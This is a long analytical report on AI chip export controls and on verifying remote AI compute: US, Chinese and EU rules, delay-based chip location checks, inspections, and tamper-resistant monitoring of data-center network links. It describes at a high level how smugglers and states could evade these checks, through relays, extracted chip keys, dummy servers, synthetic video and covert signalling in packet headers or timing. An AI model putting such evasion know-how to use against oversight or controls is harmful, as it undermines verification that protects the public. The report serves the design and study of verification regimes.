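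In its press release, *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026), the agency states that the Treasury Department and the National Security Council wrote the rule and directed its release. WilmerHale takes this unusual arrangement as a sign that agencies disagreed over whether to issue the rule.

### Five more countries

Suppliers now also need a license to send advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil, whoever the customer is. BIS considers the risk of diversion in these countries unacceptable, and the Commerce Secretary can add other countries. When reviewing license applications, BIS will consider how well a country enforces its own export controls and how closely it cooperates with the agency, according to National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026).

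Recipients with an American headquarters or ultimate parent are exempt if the supplier files monthly reports. Each report is due on the first business day of the following month and lists the parties and their parents, the destination, any further end users, the product, its TPP, the quantity and the date. The reports will give BIS a fairly detailed record of where American companies' chips were sent in these five countries, but they can't show whether the chips stayed there.

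An American company's data center in Malaysia can therefore receive chips without a license but may need one before it rents 800 H100s to a Chinese firm. The exemption may not last. According to Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer, the president recently spoke about possible restrictions on American companies' data centers abroad, though it is not yet clear whether a policy will follow.

BIS is also pressuring host governments by threatening countries that tolerate evasion with import restrictions, new license requirements and a lower status in the export control system. Malaysia has started to act on its own. Its trade minister announced in November that data centers would have to disclose their GPU imports and power use, The Vanguard USA reports. Comparing the two could reveal a site whose power use doesn't match the chips it has declared.

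### The United Arab Emirates

Law firms' summaries of the terms for the UAE appear to contradict each other, mostly because of how the rules were drafted. Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026) lists a new license requirement for chips going there, while *'AI Diffusion' 2.0* finds that the November rule preserves the country's favorable treatment. In July 2026, BIS moved the UAE into a group of close partners that generally don't need licenses for these chips, but kept a license requirement for the UAE itself. The November rule abolished the worldwide license requirement, so it had to name the UAE separately to keep this arrangement. According to A&O Shearman, whose account is the clearest, a supplier needs a license only where the July rule required one, and BIS presumes that it will approve the application.

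Some buyers need no license. Mondaq's *BIS Upgrades The UAE From Country Group D To Country Group A* (2026) lists these buyers, which include Emirati government agencies and eight American companies with their subsidiaries: Amazon, Apple, Google, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI, Oracle and xAI. G42 and its cloud company, Core42, are on the list for 270 days. Their approval expires on April 6, 2027, according to Mondaq's *Moving Up The Country Ladder* (2026). To stay on the list, they must become "U.S. companies" or pass a case-by-case review that covers their compliance record.

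The company that receives a shipment and all the shipment's end users must be on the list. G42, OpenAI and Oracle, the three main companies behind Stargate UAE, are currently on it. If G42 drops off in April, chips for later parts of the campus could need licenses, though BIS would probably grant them. Approved companies must also follow the new rule on restricted customers.

The public knows much less about how these companies must guard the chips. In November 2025, the Commerce Department approved the sale of up to 35,000 of Nvidia's GB300 chips, or their equivalent, to each of G42 and Humain, a Saudi state-backed AI company. The department said both would have to meet rigorous security and reporting requirements, but its announcement didn't specify them. Mondaq's *BIS Eases Export Controls On The UAE* (2026) describes a financial condition. Under a May 2025 framework, the UAE reaffirmed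 a commitment to match its own AI projects with investments in American ones. These sources don't show whether the security terms include guards, staff screening and inspections, or mainly require regular counts of the chips.

### The AI Diffusion Rule and its trusted data centers

The November rule formally abolished an American system that would have regulated foreign data centers much more directly. The Bureau of Industry and Security published the *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion*, usually called the AI Diffusion Rule, in January 2025, in the last days of the Biden administration. It set a worldwide license requirement for advanced chips, with different rules for different groups of countries. Industry and allied governments objected, and the Trump administration announced in May 2025 that it wouldn't enforce the rule.

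The US Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) created its program for trusted data centers in October 2024 to ensure high standards of physical security and cybersecurity at sites with advanced AI systems, according to Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg's *Export License Exception Expanded*. An operator that passed one demanding review became a "validated end user", and suppliers could then ship to it without a separate license for each order. The host government also had to assure the US government that the technology would be "safe and secure", Export Compliance Daily (2024) reported.

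The Diffusion Rule split the program into a universal status, for companies that wanted to build in many countries, and a national status. Some of the security requirements were to apply from January 2026, according to Trade Compliance Resource Hub's *U.S. Tightens Controls on Advanced Computing Chips and Global AI Diffusion* (2025).

The universal status came with conditions on where the chips could go. The regulation, which CustomsMobile reproduces, required a company to notify BIS 60 days before moving chips between countries or building a data center in a new one. BIS could then demand a license or set further conditions. Companies from the most trusted countries could put no more than 25 percent of their AI computing power outside those countries. A company with 100,000 H100s could have kept up to 25,000 of them in places such as the Gulf or Southeast Asia. The limit would have capped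 the share of a company's computing that a host state in those regions could seize or an enemy could bomb.

The Diffusion Rule also controlled exports of model weights for the first time. The control covered certain advanced models whose developers keep the weights private, according to the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Public Information for Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion*. In return for accepting safety and security measures, countries and companies would get the best American models and the chips to train them, as Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg's *Tougher Export Controls, New License Exceptions Aim to Protect AI* describes.

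Both the weights control and the data center program are now gone. An American laboratory that wants to copy its best model to a foreign data center no longer faces an export control written for such transfers. Since BIS never enforced the Diffusion Rule, little has changed in practice so far. More importantly, BIS lost a ready-made way to make physical security a condition of getting chips. It can still attach conditions to individual licenses, but it has fewer chances to do so because most shipments to friendly countries don't need a license.

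### Bills in Congress

The Chip Security Act, which Senator Tom Cotton introduced in May 2025, would bar exports of advanced chips that lack a way to verify their location, for instance by timing how long their signed replies take to reach a trusted server. This requirement would take effect within 180 days of the bill becoming law. Sellers would also have to tell the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) if they learned that a chip had moved, changed hands or been tampered with.

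This would help against smuggling, which the monthly reports can't detect, but would do little to enforce the limit on rentals. A chip in Frankfurt gives the same location whether a Chinese company or a German bank is renting it.

The SAFE AI Act would put government evaluators inside AI companies. They could ask about experiments and unreleased models that customer lists and location checks would not reveal. *The strongest AI bills yet*, a December 2026 article in the news outlet Transformer, describes the bill as a discussion draft with one Republican backer. Most of the act's measures would take 18 months to start.

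Government evaluators would have to follow the site's security rules. In a facility built to the SL5 draft, an evaluator without the highest clearance would need an escort. If a company could choose the escort and decide which terminals the evaluator may use, it would control much of what the government saw. A law that gives evaluators access therefore also needs to specify who screens them and whether the company can turn them away.

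### China's draft and European law

On October 16, 2026, China proposed export controls on 23 AI technologies. AsiaOne's *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (2026) reports that the draft covers deploying restricted models overseas but not access through websites, apps or programming interfaces. Technology already public through open-source releases or papers is exempt. Until a final list takes effect, companies must register exports of the listed technologies in advance, according to ChinaTalk's *MOFCOM's New Rules and the Future of Chinese AI* (2026).

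China would control where a model's weights go but let foreign users connect to the model. American policy is nearly the reverse, since the United States has dropped its control on weights and now restricts who may connect to its chips.

A Chinese company that hosted a restricted model in Southeast Asia, for example in a Malaysian data center, would have to meet Beijing's requirements for the model, and the data center's operator might need an American license for the chips that run it. The company could avoid both requirements by keeping the model in China on chips it already owns and selling access over the internet. If the draft takes effect, more of China's strongest closed models will probably stay in China, where foreign verifiers would have the most trouble reaching them.

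Article 55 of Europe's AI Act requires developers of general-purpose models that pose a "systemic risk" to provide adequate cybersecurity for the model and its physical infrastructure. The article contains no building standard comparable to ICD 705, so developers have considerable freedom to decide what is adequate. They can also host the model outside Europe.

### Building, chip, weights or customer

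| Measure | Status in early December 2026 | What it mainly regulates | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|---|
| US limit of 12 million TPP | In force | The customer | How well anyone guards the building |
| US licenses for five more countries | In force | The chip's destination | Where the chip goes later, if nobody reports it |
| UAE list of approved buyers | In force | The company that receives the chip | Security terms the public can check |
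| Trusted data center program | Abolished | The building and the chips inside | — |
| Diffusion Rule's weights control | Abolished, never enforced | The weights | — |
| Chip Security Act | Bill | The chip's location | Who uses the chip, and for what |
| SAFE AI Act | Discussion draft | The developer's work | Sites run by companies outside US jurisdiction |
| China's export controls | Draft | The weights and other technology | Foreign users who connect over the internet |
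| EU AI Act, Article 55 | In force | The model and its infrastructure | The country, and the standard of construction |

The only American measure in the table that dealt directly with the building is the program BIS has just abolished. Unless a license adds its own terms, a data center abroad can comply with US export rules without a mantrap, a shielded rack or a vetted technician. Those rules serve the exporting state, so a model owner that wants to protect its weights at such a site has to negotiate its own security terms.

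## How can a distant party check where the chips are?

The monthly reports to BIS will record where suppliers sent their chips, but chips can move after delivery. *Should We Track AI Chips?* (Tavenner, 2026) cites an estimate that smugglers took more than 450,000 advanced AI chips into China in 2024 and 2025. The estimate is very uncertain because researchers have to infer it from the schemes that investigators happened to uncover. Jacob Feldgoise of Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) told Tavenner that the long supply chain is partly to blame. A chip may pass through a server manufacturer, a distributor and a reseller on its way to the user, and each sale is a chance to divert it.

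The easiest clue to a chip's location is the internet address of its server. In October 2026 the security firm Lava found 32 of Nvidia's B300 chips behind addresses that location databases assign to China, according to The Vanguard USA's *Exposed GPU monitors reveal Nvidia B300s on China IPs* (2026). Lava warned that this doesn't prove where the chips are, since anyone can route traffic through another country. An operator can also fool satellite positioning by feeding a GPS receiver false signals. Delay-based location verification relies on the time a signal needs to travel, which is harder to fake.

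### Timing a signed reply

A trusted server in a known place sends the chip a challenge, such as an unpredictable random number. The chip signs the challenge with its secret key and sends the result back. The server checks the signature, which identifies the chip, and measures how long the exchange took, which limits how far away the chip can be. Because the challenge is new each time, the operator can't reuse an old reply.

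Light travels through optical fiber at about 200 kilometers per millisecond. The message has to go there and back, so each millisecond of the round trip adds at most 100 kilometers to the possible distance between the server and the chip.

Suppose two trusted servers stand 500 kilometers apart. Server A gets a signed reply from a chip in 3 milliseconds, so the chip is within 300 kilometers of A. Server B gets one in 4 milliseconds, so the chip is within 400 kilometers of B. The chip must be where the two circles overlap, a lens-shaped area 200 kilometers wide and 480 kilometers long. If the owner had moved the chip to a country 1,000 kilometers from A, a reply to A over fiber would have taken at least 10 milliseconds.

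Radio waves travel through air about 50 percent faster than light travels through fiber. An operator using a chain of microwave links could therefore be up to 150 kilometers away for each millisecond of round-trip time, and a verifier who wants a strict physical limit should use that figure.

*Location Verification for AI Chips*, an implementation guide with no named author, recommends that each server repeat the measurement about 20 times and keep the fastest result, because congestion only adds time. Most accelerators can't run the exchange themselves, so an ordinary processor in the same server relays the messages. That processor must not be able to copy the accelerator's key, or it could answer from somewhere else without the accelerator.

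The guide also suggests that the servers time messages to one another to learn how delay relates to distance on the local network. Real cables take detours and routers add delay, so this calibration gives much smaller circles than a calculation from the speed of light. It also makes the result less certain, because an operator who rents a straighter or less busy cable than usual can make the chips seem closer than they are. O'Gara, Kulp and colleagues (2025), in *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development*, worry more about such faster replies than about slower ones, and recommend many measurements from many servers.

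A slow reply is weak evidence of where a chip is, because it could come from a smuggled chip in China or from a legally located chip nearby on a busy network. O'Gara and colleagues suggest that a regulator could presume a chip is in a forbidden place whenever the timing can't rule that out. This is workable only if there are enough servers near legitimate data centers for honest operators to pass the check easily.

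### Tests on rented chips

Alpay and Alpay (2026), in *Unprivileged Topology Certificates for Cloud GPU Attestation*, tested the timing part on rented GPUs using RIPE Atlas, a public global network of small measuring devices. The nearest device to an Nvidia B200 got a reply in 0.79 milliseconds, which put the machine within 79 kilometers of that device. Measurements from 168 devices together placed it within 44 kilometers of the data center the provider had named and ruled out all 11 false locations tested. For an older V100, the nearest honest device could only place the machine within 298 kilometers, and the combined estimate was within 270 kilometers of the named site.

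A sparser set of measurements, with replies from 30 reference points, did much worse. The tightest circle had a radius of 3,168 kilometers, and the timing couldn't distinguish a site in Sofia from one in Reykjavik. One of the RIPE Atlas devices reported an impossibly fast reply because its registered location was wrong. The verifier therefore has to check where its own servers are as well as where the chips are.

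These accuracies are enough to tell whether a chip is in Malaysia or China, but not which side of a nearby border it is on. AI Frontiers' *Can “Location Verification” Stop AI Chip Smuggling?* cites research suggesting that fewer than 500 servers could give good accuracy worldwide. The guide proposes concentrating them around large export markets and along the borders of restricted countries.

The rental companies weren't trying to deceive anyone, as far as is known. But the host machine sent the timed replies without a signature from the GPU, so a dishonest provider could have answered from one city while the GPU ran in another. Alpay and Alpay propose fingerprinting the GPU by measuring how long each part of the chip takes to reach different regions of memory. One full measurement takes about 2.5 seconds, though, so it isn't clear what would stop a provider from answering the quick timing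 test locally and passing the slower fingerprint test to a chip thousands of kilometers away.

### How much distance can a relay hide?

In a relay, a smuggler moves the chip to a banned country, keeps a connection at the approved site, and forwards the challenge and the reply between the site and the chip over fiber. The relay adds delay, but the verifier has to tolerate some delay because honest replies vary with the load on routers and servers. A verifier that rejected every reply slower than the fastest honest one would often accuse honest operators.

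Rajaraman, Ladd and colleagues (2026), in *5G CATS*, give a formula for the distance a smuggler can hide within this tolerance:

hideable distance = fiber speed × (accepted delay − fastest honest delay) / 2

If the fastest honest reply takes 2 milliseconds and the verifier accepts anything up to 12, a smuggler can use the 10-millisecond difference to hide up to 1,000 kilometers of extra fiber each way. The verifier can allow for a steady delay, so only variation in the delay creates this margin.

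5G CATS is designed to reduce that variation. It puts a 5G radio inside the same sealed package as the GPU, so the reply doesn't pass through the operator's own software and network equipment. A licensed phone company runs a private 5G cell at each approved site, using a low-latency form of 5G made for applications such as remote surgery. The verifier accepts replies up to the 99.9th percentile of honest delays, so one honest reply in a thousand fails. Rajaraman and colleagues simulated 20,000 exchanges with this setup and 20,000 with default 5G.

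| Simulated result | Default 5G | 5G CATS |
|---|---|---|
| Accepted delay | 56.40 ms | 5.72 ms |
| Gap between accepted and fastest honest delay | 39.28 ms | 2.60 ms |
| Hideable distance by the formula | 3,928 km | 260 km |
| Distance from which every relayed reply failed | 2,000 km | 300 km |

For 5G CATS, the last two rows are consistent. The formula assumes that a smuggler's relayed reply is as quick as the fastest honest one, so an unusually fast reply may pass from up to 260 kilometers away. In the simulation, 1.2 percent of replies passed at 250 kilometers and none passed at 300.

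For default 5G, the formula gives almost twice the simulated distance. The fastest honest delay it uses comes from only two unusually fast replies out of 20,000, and a smuggler couldn't count on getting replies that fast. The formula also assumes that the relay's delay adds directly to the total, but on default 5G the chip has to wait for a sending slot that comes only every 10 milliseconds. A 750-kilometer relay often added no noticeable delay because the reply still made the same slot, while a longer relay could make the reply miss that slot and wait another 10 milliseconds for the next.

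Repeated checks can detect shorter relays than a single check can. If the verifier flags any chip that fails at least 9 of its last 1,000 checks, it catches relays much shorter than 260 kilometers. When Rajaraman and colleagues applied this rule to their simulated data, it flagged all 20 relayed chips at 100 kilometers and 14 of 20 at 50 kilometers, but none of the 20 chips that were not relayed. Twenty chips are too few to establish how often the rule would wrongly flag an honest owner's chip.

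The system also must not permanently disable an honest chip that fails a check. An earlier design erased the chip's key after one failed check, and under that rule 11 of the 20 honest chips would have stopped working within 1,000 checks. 5G CATS would instead give the chip a short-lived permit after each successful check and pause the chip when the permit runs out. The location check would then also work as a remote off switch, which makes it more useful to an exporting state but harder for a foreign buyer to accept.

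All these figures come from a simulated cell with a single chip, a clear line of sight and no other traffic. Rajaraman and colleagues didn't simulate the check against the phone company's records, which is meant to expose a fake 5G cell. They also left out two features of low-latency 5G that should shorten the delay, and they don't know how many chips one cell could serve. The design needs new chip packages, so it wouldn't work on hardware already installed.

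### When the chip's key isn't secret

Like other uses of remote attestation, timing checks fail if the owner extracts the chip's key. The owner could load the key onto a device at the approved site, which would answer every challenge promptly because it wouldn't need to relay them to the real chip working elsewhere.

Tee and Happel, in *GPU Fingerprinting for Location Verification* (2026), propose identifying chips by physical differences between them instead of by stored keys. Their method recognized chips with up to 100 percent accuracy in small tests, but they haven't shown that it can do the harder task of recognizing one chip among hundreds of thousands. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (2025) proposes keeping the keys but protecting them better against physical attack, which again requires new hardware.

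Smugglers who resell servers for profit may not have the skill to extract keys from thousands of chips, and each extraction adds to their costs. A state with its own chip laboratories is better equipped to do it. If a rival makes its own chips, a treaty partner would also have to trust keys installed in the rival's factory. The method finds only chips that are on a list, and a chip that never responds could be in a secret data center, in a warehouse or in the trash.

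### Nvidia's location software

In December 2025, Nvidia announced software that customers could choose to install for monitoring large numbers of GPUs. An Nvidia official said the software could approximate a chip's location from communication delays with Nvidia's servers, according to TRT World's *Nvidia developing chip location tech to curb AI processor smuggling*. China's cybersecurity regulator questioned whether such features could give the United States a secret way into the systems. Nvidia denied this and said in its announcement that its GPUs have no hardware tracking, kill switches or backdoors.

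The product, Fleet Intelligence, became generally available in May 2026. Nvidia says the customer installs a small program on each server that sends GPU data to an Nvidia service but can't change anything. Once a day, or on demand, the service also checks each GPU's remote attestation, a signed proof of the chip's identity, but only on the Blackwell and Vera Rubin generations. The software can monitor the older Hopper chips, including the H100 and H200, but without this proof.

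Participation has since become less voluntary. In November, Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia tightens tracking of AI GPUs in Southeast Asia* reported that cloud companies in the region had to enroll to become official Nvidia partners, a status that brings preferred access to chips. *Nvidia To Use Fleet Intelligence Tool To Combat GPU Smuggling* (Martin, 2026) reports that on November 30, Nvidia said it would require the software at all neoclouds (companies that specialize in renting out AI chips) outside the United States. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, was due to testify to Congress that week about China's access to the company's products.

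Nvidia says Fleet Intelligence now covers more than 100,000 GPUs. That is less than a quarter of the number of chips that smugglers may have taken into China in two years, and customers who agree to monitoring are probably not the ones most likely to smuggle. Rajaraman and colleagues note that operators can disable or remove a program on their own machines. Under the new requirement, a server that doesn't report is suspicious, but that helps only if somebody follows up. TechRadar's *Buying Nvidia GPUs overseas now comes with new strict guidelines attached* found no published enforcement procedure and no penalties. TecnoAndroid's *Nvidia Fleet Intelligence obbligatorio per i neocloud esteri* (2026) adds that Nvidia hasn't given a start date or explained exactly how it will verify locations.

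### What it costs

*Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (Avellar and Grunewald, 2026) estimates that delay-based checks would cost under $1 million for firmware development and $2.5 million to $12.5 million a year to run the servers. An earlier IAPS study, *Location Verification for AI Chips*, estimated that the whole scheme would cost less than $1 million for several years. Both estimates are tiny compared with the value of the chips. Neither includes the cost of the investigators who would have to act on the alarms, and BIS is chronically short of staff.

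CSET simulated more than 10 million scenarios, and physical inspections never found more diverted chips per dollar than timing checks did. CSET also judged five groups of methods by whether they are verifiable, accurate, secure and repeatable, and concluded that only timing checks and physical inspections currently meet all four criteria. Feldgoise told Tavenner that timing checks still have serious limitations and that inspections are a useful supplement, especially once a chip is under suspicion.

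### Papers, cameras and chips in the mail

Timing checks can't locate a chip that is switched off, so they can't detect anything that happens to it between the factory and the data center. Avellar and Grunewald compare timing checks with other methods that a government could introduce within about a year. They rate a method's effectiveness as high if even a well-funded, state-linked opponent would find it difficult to evade, and as low if a moderately equipped opponent could defeat it alone.

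| Method | Effectiveness | Intrusiveness | Main way to cheat |
|---|---|---|---|
| Document checks | Low | Not invasive | Forged papers, shell companies |
| Site visits | High | Invasive | Dummy equipment, impostors |
| Fixed cameras | Medium | Relatively invasive, during setup only | Synthetic video |
| Guided video tours | Medium | Relatively invasive | Synthetic video, staged rooms |
| Short-notice chip returns | High | Relatively invasive | Swapped serial numbers, replicas |
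| Delay-based checks | High | Not invasive | Relays, compromised servers, stolen keys |

Avellar and Grunewald based the ratings on their own judgment and didn't test the methods. Their high rating for delay-based checks looks generous when the opponent is state-linked, holds the chips and can work on their keys.

An auditor can check documents by picking some chips at random and tracing each one from the manufacturer to its final building through contracts, shipping papers and delivery records. This can expose a careless seller, but it does little against a company that forges its papers, and the records often stop once a foreign reseller takes the chips.

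Fixed cameras let an auditor watch a server hall without traveling. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) already uses cameras in tamper-indicating housings to monitor nuclear material. Avellar and Grunewald worry most that an operator could replace the footage with a convincing AI-generated fake. They recommend cameras that sign their own footage, with each camera in view of another so that nobody can touch one unseen. Laser scanners could cover the same area, so a cheat would have to fool two kinds of sensor at once.

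On a guided video tour, an employee carries the camera and follows the auditor's directions, such as to hold up a code, walk to a particular rack or open a server. Unpredictable requests make a prepared video useless, though real-time fakes are improving. The employee also controls everything off camera and could be filming in a different building from the one on the license.

In a short-notice return, the owner brings the chip to the inspectors. BIS would name a chip by its serial number, and the owner would have 24 to 48 hours to deliver it to a nearby American embassy, consulate or commercial office. A chip in another country would be hard to deliver in time. The method needs a central register of chips and embassy staff who can recognize a replica. CSET rates the method lower than Avellar and Grunewald do, and found that mail-in inspections fall short on security. They probably disagree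 about how well the staff can tell a genuine chip from a good copy, and a signed reply from the chip at the embassy would help staff do that.

Returning a chip also creates a security risk for its owner, because a foreign government that has held it for two days could have altered the hardware. A laboratory that follows the SL5 draft would have good reason to refuse to reinstall it, and a rival state would almost certainly refuse.

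### The dummy servers

American prosecutors allege that smugglers fooled inspectors during site visits, even though inspectors can see and touch the equipment. In 2026 the prosecutors indicted three men connected with the server manufacturer Super Micro, including an executive, for conspiring to smuggle servers with Nvidia chips to China. GZERO Media's *How China gets the AI chips it’s not supposed to have* puts the value of the servers at $510 million.

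According to the indictment, the real machines had already left for China when the inspectors came. The smugglers had replaced them with non-working replicas in repackaged boxes, with manufacturer's labels and serial-number stickers. GZERO Media reports that they used a hairdryer to remove labels and serial numbers. One defendant allegedly attended the inspection posing as an assistant from the inspected company's local law firm.

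The inspectors could apparently match the stickers to their list, but a sticker is easy to move. Avellar and Grunewald advise inspectors to check the identity of everyone who meets them, look for damaged labels and make sure the equipment works. The strongest test is to switch on a server and have its chip sign a fresh challenge, which an empty box can't do. Delay-based checks use the same kind of signature, and to fake it a smuggler would have to extract the chip's keys, which is much harder than moving a sticker.

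Inspections also require honest inspectors. Local salespeople at Nvidia and Super Micro often do the checks, though they earn money by selling to the same customers. GZERO Media notes that prosecutors have accused some inspectors of working with smugglers.

### How many chips to check

An inspector who tests every chip in a large data center would be there for weeks, but a random sample can reveal a large theft quickly. Suppose a share *p* of the chips is missing. One random check finds a chip in its place with probability 1 − *p*, and *n* checks all do so with probability (1 − *p*)^*n*. The chance of finding at least one missing chip is therefore:

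1 − (1 − *p*)^*n*

If 5 percent of the chips are missing, an inspector who checks 60 at random has a 95 percent chance of picking at least one of the missing ones. For the same chance, the inspector needs about 300 checks if 1 percent are missing and about 3,000 if 0.1 percent are missing. The total number of chips hardly matters as long as the sample is a small part of it, so 300 checks work about as well for 100,000 chips as for 20,000.

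But a small percentage of a large site is still a lot of computing. One percent of 100,000 H100s is 1,000 chips, more than the roughly 760 that make up the American limit on renting to restricted companies. An inspector who makes 60 checks would miss a theft of that size more often than not.

The formula assumes each check is reliable. If half of the missing chips have been replaced by dummies that pass the check, the chance of catching a 5 percent theft with 60 checks falls from 95 percent to 78 percent. If every missing chip has such a dummy, no number of checks will reveal the theft. The operator also must not know the sample in advance, or they can move working machines to where the inspector will look.

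Sampling also affects the case for chip returns. Avellar and Grunewald argue that return requests would add little to the normal work of replacing broken hardware, and cite a study in which operators replaced about 0.45 percent of 1,056 GPUs a year. At that rate, a site with 10,000 chips replaces 45 a year, so 300 requests would add more than six times the normal work. Their argument holds if BIS spreads the requests across all the chips in a country, but BIS would then learn much less about any one building.

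Timing checks avoid the trade-off because a server can test every connected chip every day. Avellar and Grunewald therefore suggest using them first to flag suspicious cases, then following up with video and visiting the most suspicious ones. They also warn against checking only what an owner has declared. Early IAEA inspections focused on declared nuclear facilities, which contributed to the agency's failure to detect Iraq's secret weapons program.

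### Chips with no outside connection

Location checks conflict with the SL5 draft. Chips on its isolated network can't answer a distant server, and its ban on wireless equipment in Red Zones rules out the 5G design. O'Gara and colleagues list as an open question whether location checks are compatible with isolated networks.

One option is to put the trusted server inside the building. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* notes that a server very close to the chip can make the measurement much more precise. For example, a round trip of 10 microseconds would show that the chip is within one kilometer of the server. The paper also describes a version in which the chip measures its own distance and reports only that it is in a permitted area. A daily result for each chip would fit easily under an egress cap and reveal nothing about what the chips compute.

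The verifier would then have to be sure that nobody had moved or altered its server. Guarding one sealed server is much easier than guarding thousands of GPUs, but the server would be in a hall that the other party controls.

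## Can monitored data links show what a distant data center is computing?

A location check can show that 10,000 chips are in Frankfurt, but not whether they are answering customers' questions or training a forbidden model. Several recent proposals involve monitoring data links to find out. Operators send instructions to an AI data center and collect its results from outside, so this traffic has to cross the building's boundary. If a recorder on every cable keeps a log that neither side can falsify, an auditor can pick any stretch of traffic months later and ask the operator to show which computation produced it.

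The operator keeps the data, and the auditor holds only hashes of it. Most of the detailed design work comes from Naci Cankaya, a researcher at MIRI, and a small group of co-authors, so the proposals share many assumptions.

### A cheat who wants to stay hidden

The prover runs the data center and has to show that it follows an agreement, and the verifier checks. Cankaya's *A System Overview for Near-Term, Low-Trust AI Compute Verification* assumes the hardest case, in which each party is a government working with all its domestic companies and has some of the world's best hackers. In this case, the prover wants to break the agreement unnoticed, and the verifier wants to steal the prover's weights, code and training data.

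The design treats both as covert adversaries, which cheat only if they expect not to be caught. The idea comes from the cryptographers Aumann and Lindell. Such a party won't openly cut the verifier's cables or expel its inspectors, because that would give the game away. Checks deter it if:

chance of detection × cost of being caught > gain from cheating

Suppose a secret training run is worth $10 billion to a state, and discovery would cost it $100 billion in lost trade and a collapsed agreement. The expected cost of cheating exceeds the benefit once the chance of detection is above 10 percent. A single audit with a 5 percent chance of finding the run isn't enough to deter the state. But if the run lasts a year and the verifier carries out 12 such audits independently, the chance that at least one finds it is 46 percent, and the expected cost rises to $46 billion.

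In ordinary computer security, an attacker can try repeatedly and needs to succeed only once. The verifier's job is much easier because a covert adversary has to stay hidden every time.

The condition fails if the gain from cheating is large enough. A state that expects a secret AI project to give it lasting dominance may not be deterred by any penalty its rivals can threaten, particularly if they would discover the project too late to respond. The penalty also depends on whether anyone can prove intent. A hash may fail to match because of cheating, a software bug or a cosmic ray that flipped a bit. If the state in the example can pass off half of all detections as malfunctions, its expected cost falls from $46 billion to $23 billion. But if the verifier treats every malfunction as a violation, the agreement won't last long. Cankaya wants the parties to learn the system's normal error patterns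 in advance and agree on steps of increasing disclosure that end in a clear finding, but doesn't specify what those steps would involve.

### The secure gateway

The design that Cankaya and colleagues published in April 2026 puts a Secure Gateway Device on every link between the data center and the outside world. Data travel in packets, each with a payload (the content) and a header (delivery details such as addresses and connection numbers). The gateway handles them as follows:

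1. It receives the traffic after the data center has removed the encryption used on the public internet. If the operator also encrypts traffic inside the building, the gateway records the encrypted version and the operator keeps the keys for a later audit.
2. It overwrites the header fields that a sender can choose freely, because they could carry a hidden message. Some get a fixed value and others a random number.
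3. It holds the packets for a moment and releases them on a fixed schedule, which removes messages hidden in their timing.
4. It calculates a hash of the payloads in each group of packets.
5. It sends the hashes, and nothing else, to the verifier over a separate optical fiber.

A passive splitter on that last fiber gives the prover a copy of everything the verifier receives. The prover can recalculate the hashes from its own record of the traffic and confirm that the gateway isn't leaking secrets.

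Whoever chose the random numbers could also use them to send a message, so each side supplies its own number generator. Each generator commits to a number before either reveals one, and the gateway combines the two numbers so that neither side can steer the result.

With these arrangements, the two sides don't have to agree on a chip they both trust. Nuclear arms control researchers have tried for three decades to build such electronics, and according to Cankaya they succeeded only with extremely simple circuits. An optical splitter is much easier to check because, in its simplest form, it is two glass fibers fused together, which an inspector can examine under a microscope.

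A hash doesn't protect a message short enough to guess. If each hash covered a single token, the verifier could hash all of the roughly 200,000 tokens in a model's vocabulary and find the match. Cankaya and colleagues estimate that one specialized chip could recover a meaningful sequence of almost seven tokens within a month. To make guessing infeasible, they recommend putting at least ten tokens in each message or hashing about 100 packets together.

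The cost estimates assume a site with 100,000 GPUs that each produce 2,000 tokens per second. With about 200 bytes of formatting per token, the site sends out 40 gigabytes per second.

| Item | Estimate |
|---|---|
| Prover's record of a year's outgoing traffic | 1,260 petabytes |
| Verifier's hashes for a year | 200 petabytes |
| Hard drives for the prover's record | About €22.5 million, under 1 percent of the site's cost |
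| Added delay | Roughly 10 to 100 milliseconds |
| Developing a demonstration device | A small team of engineers for a few months |

The storage figures are deliberately pessimistic because they are based on a separate packet and hash for every token. Grouping tokens and compressing the records could reduce the storage needed by several orders of magnitude. The price covers only the drives, not the machines and electricity to run them. The delay would hardly bother a chatbot user who waits seconds for a full answer, but it would be too long for the links between chips.

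A separate estimate puts the cost of materials even lower. Cankaya's *The Fundamentals and Feasibility of Secure Network Taps* calculates that a block of 256 GPUs serving a chatbot sends out less than one gigabit per second. Even if real traffic were 100 times as heavy, equipment to record it at the edge of a 200,000-GPU site would cost $885,000, or about 0.01 percent of the price of a $9.3 billion data center. Neither estimate includes guards or the auditing site, so the links probably cost less than the rest of the system.

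### One request, from the cable to the verdict

Suppose a customer asks a model to summarize a contract. In Cankaya's system, the contract enters and the summary leaves over the same monitored link. The tap hashes the link's traffic as one stream of bytes, group by group, without distinguishing the contract or the summary from the other customers' requests, file transfers and maintenance commands mixed in with them.

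A single hash can therefore cover parts of several jobs. For example, if each hash covers 150 one-token packets and the model sends a 120-token summary followed by a 70-token answer for another customer, the first hash covers the whole summary and the first 30 tokens of the answer. The prover must produce both to account for that hash.

Both parties store the hashes and note when each one arrived. The prover also keeps the traffic, or the means to regenerate it exactly, and writes a manifest that logs which job produced which stretch of traffic.

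Weeks later, the verifier picks some hashes at random, including the one that covers the summary. The challenge goes into an isolated evaluation room over a one-way data link. The prover supplies the matching traffic, the manifest entries and the technical details needed to repeat the job.

The room contains at least three separate sets of computers, one trusted by the prover, one by the verifier and one by a third party. Each set checks that the traffic produces the committed hash, reassembles the contract and the summary, reruns the model, and compares the new summary with the recorded one. It then checks that the computation follows the agreement's rules, for example that the model is on an approved list and the customer's purpose is allowed.

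The computers compare their findings and release a result only if they agree. If they find no problem, the disclosure can be limited to the hashes the verifier asked about. The verifier learns that the prover accounted for this stretch of traffic, but nothing about the contract or the model.

A prover that can't produce data matching the hash fails the challenge outright. If the data match but the second run gives a different summary, the manifest may be false or a machine may be faulty, so the parties investigate. If the sets of computers produce different results from one another, nothing leaves the room and the parties investigate.

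Judging a customer's purpose is much harder than checking a model against a list. Cankaya expects AI models to do some of this work, and says their resistance to manipulation is an open problem. If the verifier keeps records, it can examine them again with better software, so a cheater would also have to evade detection by future software.

### How the secrets stay on site

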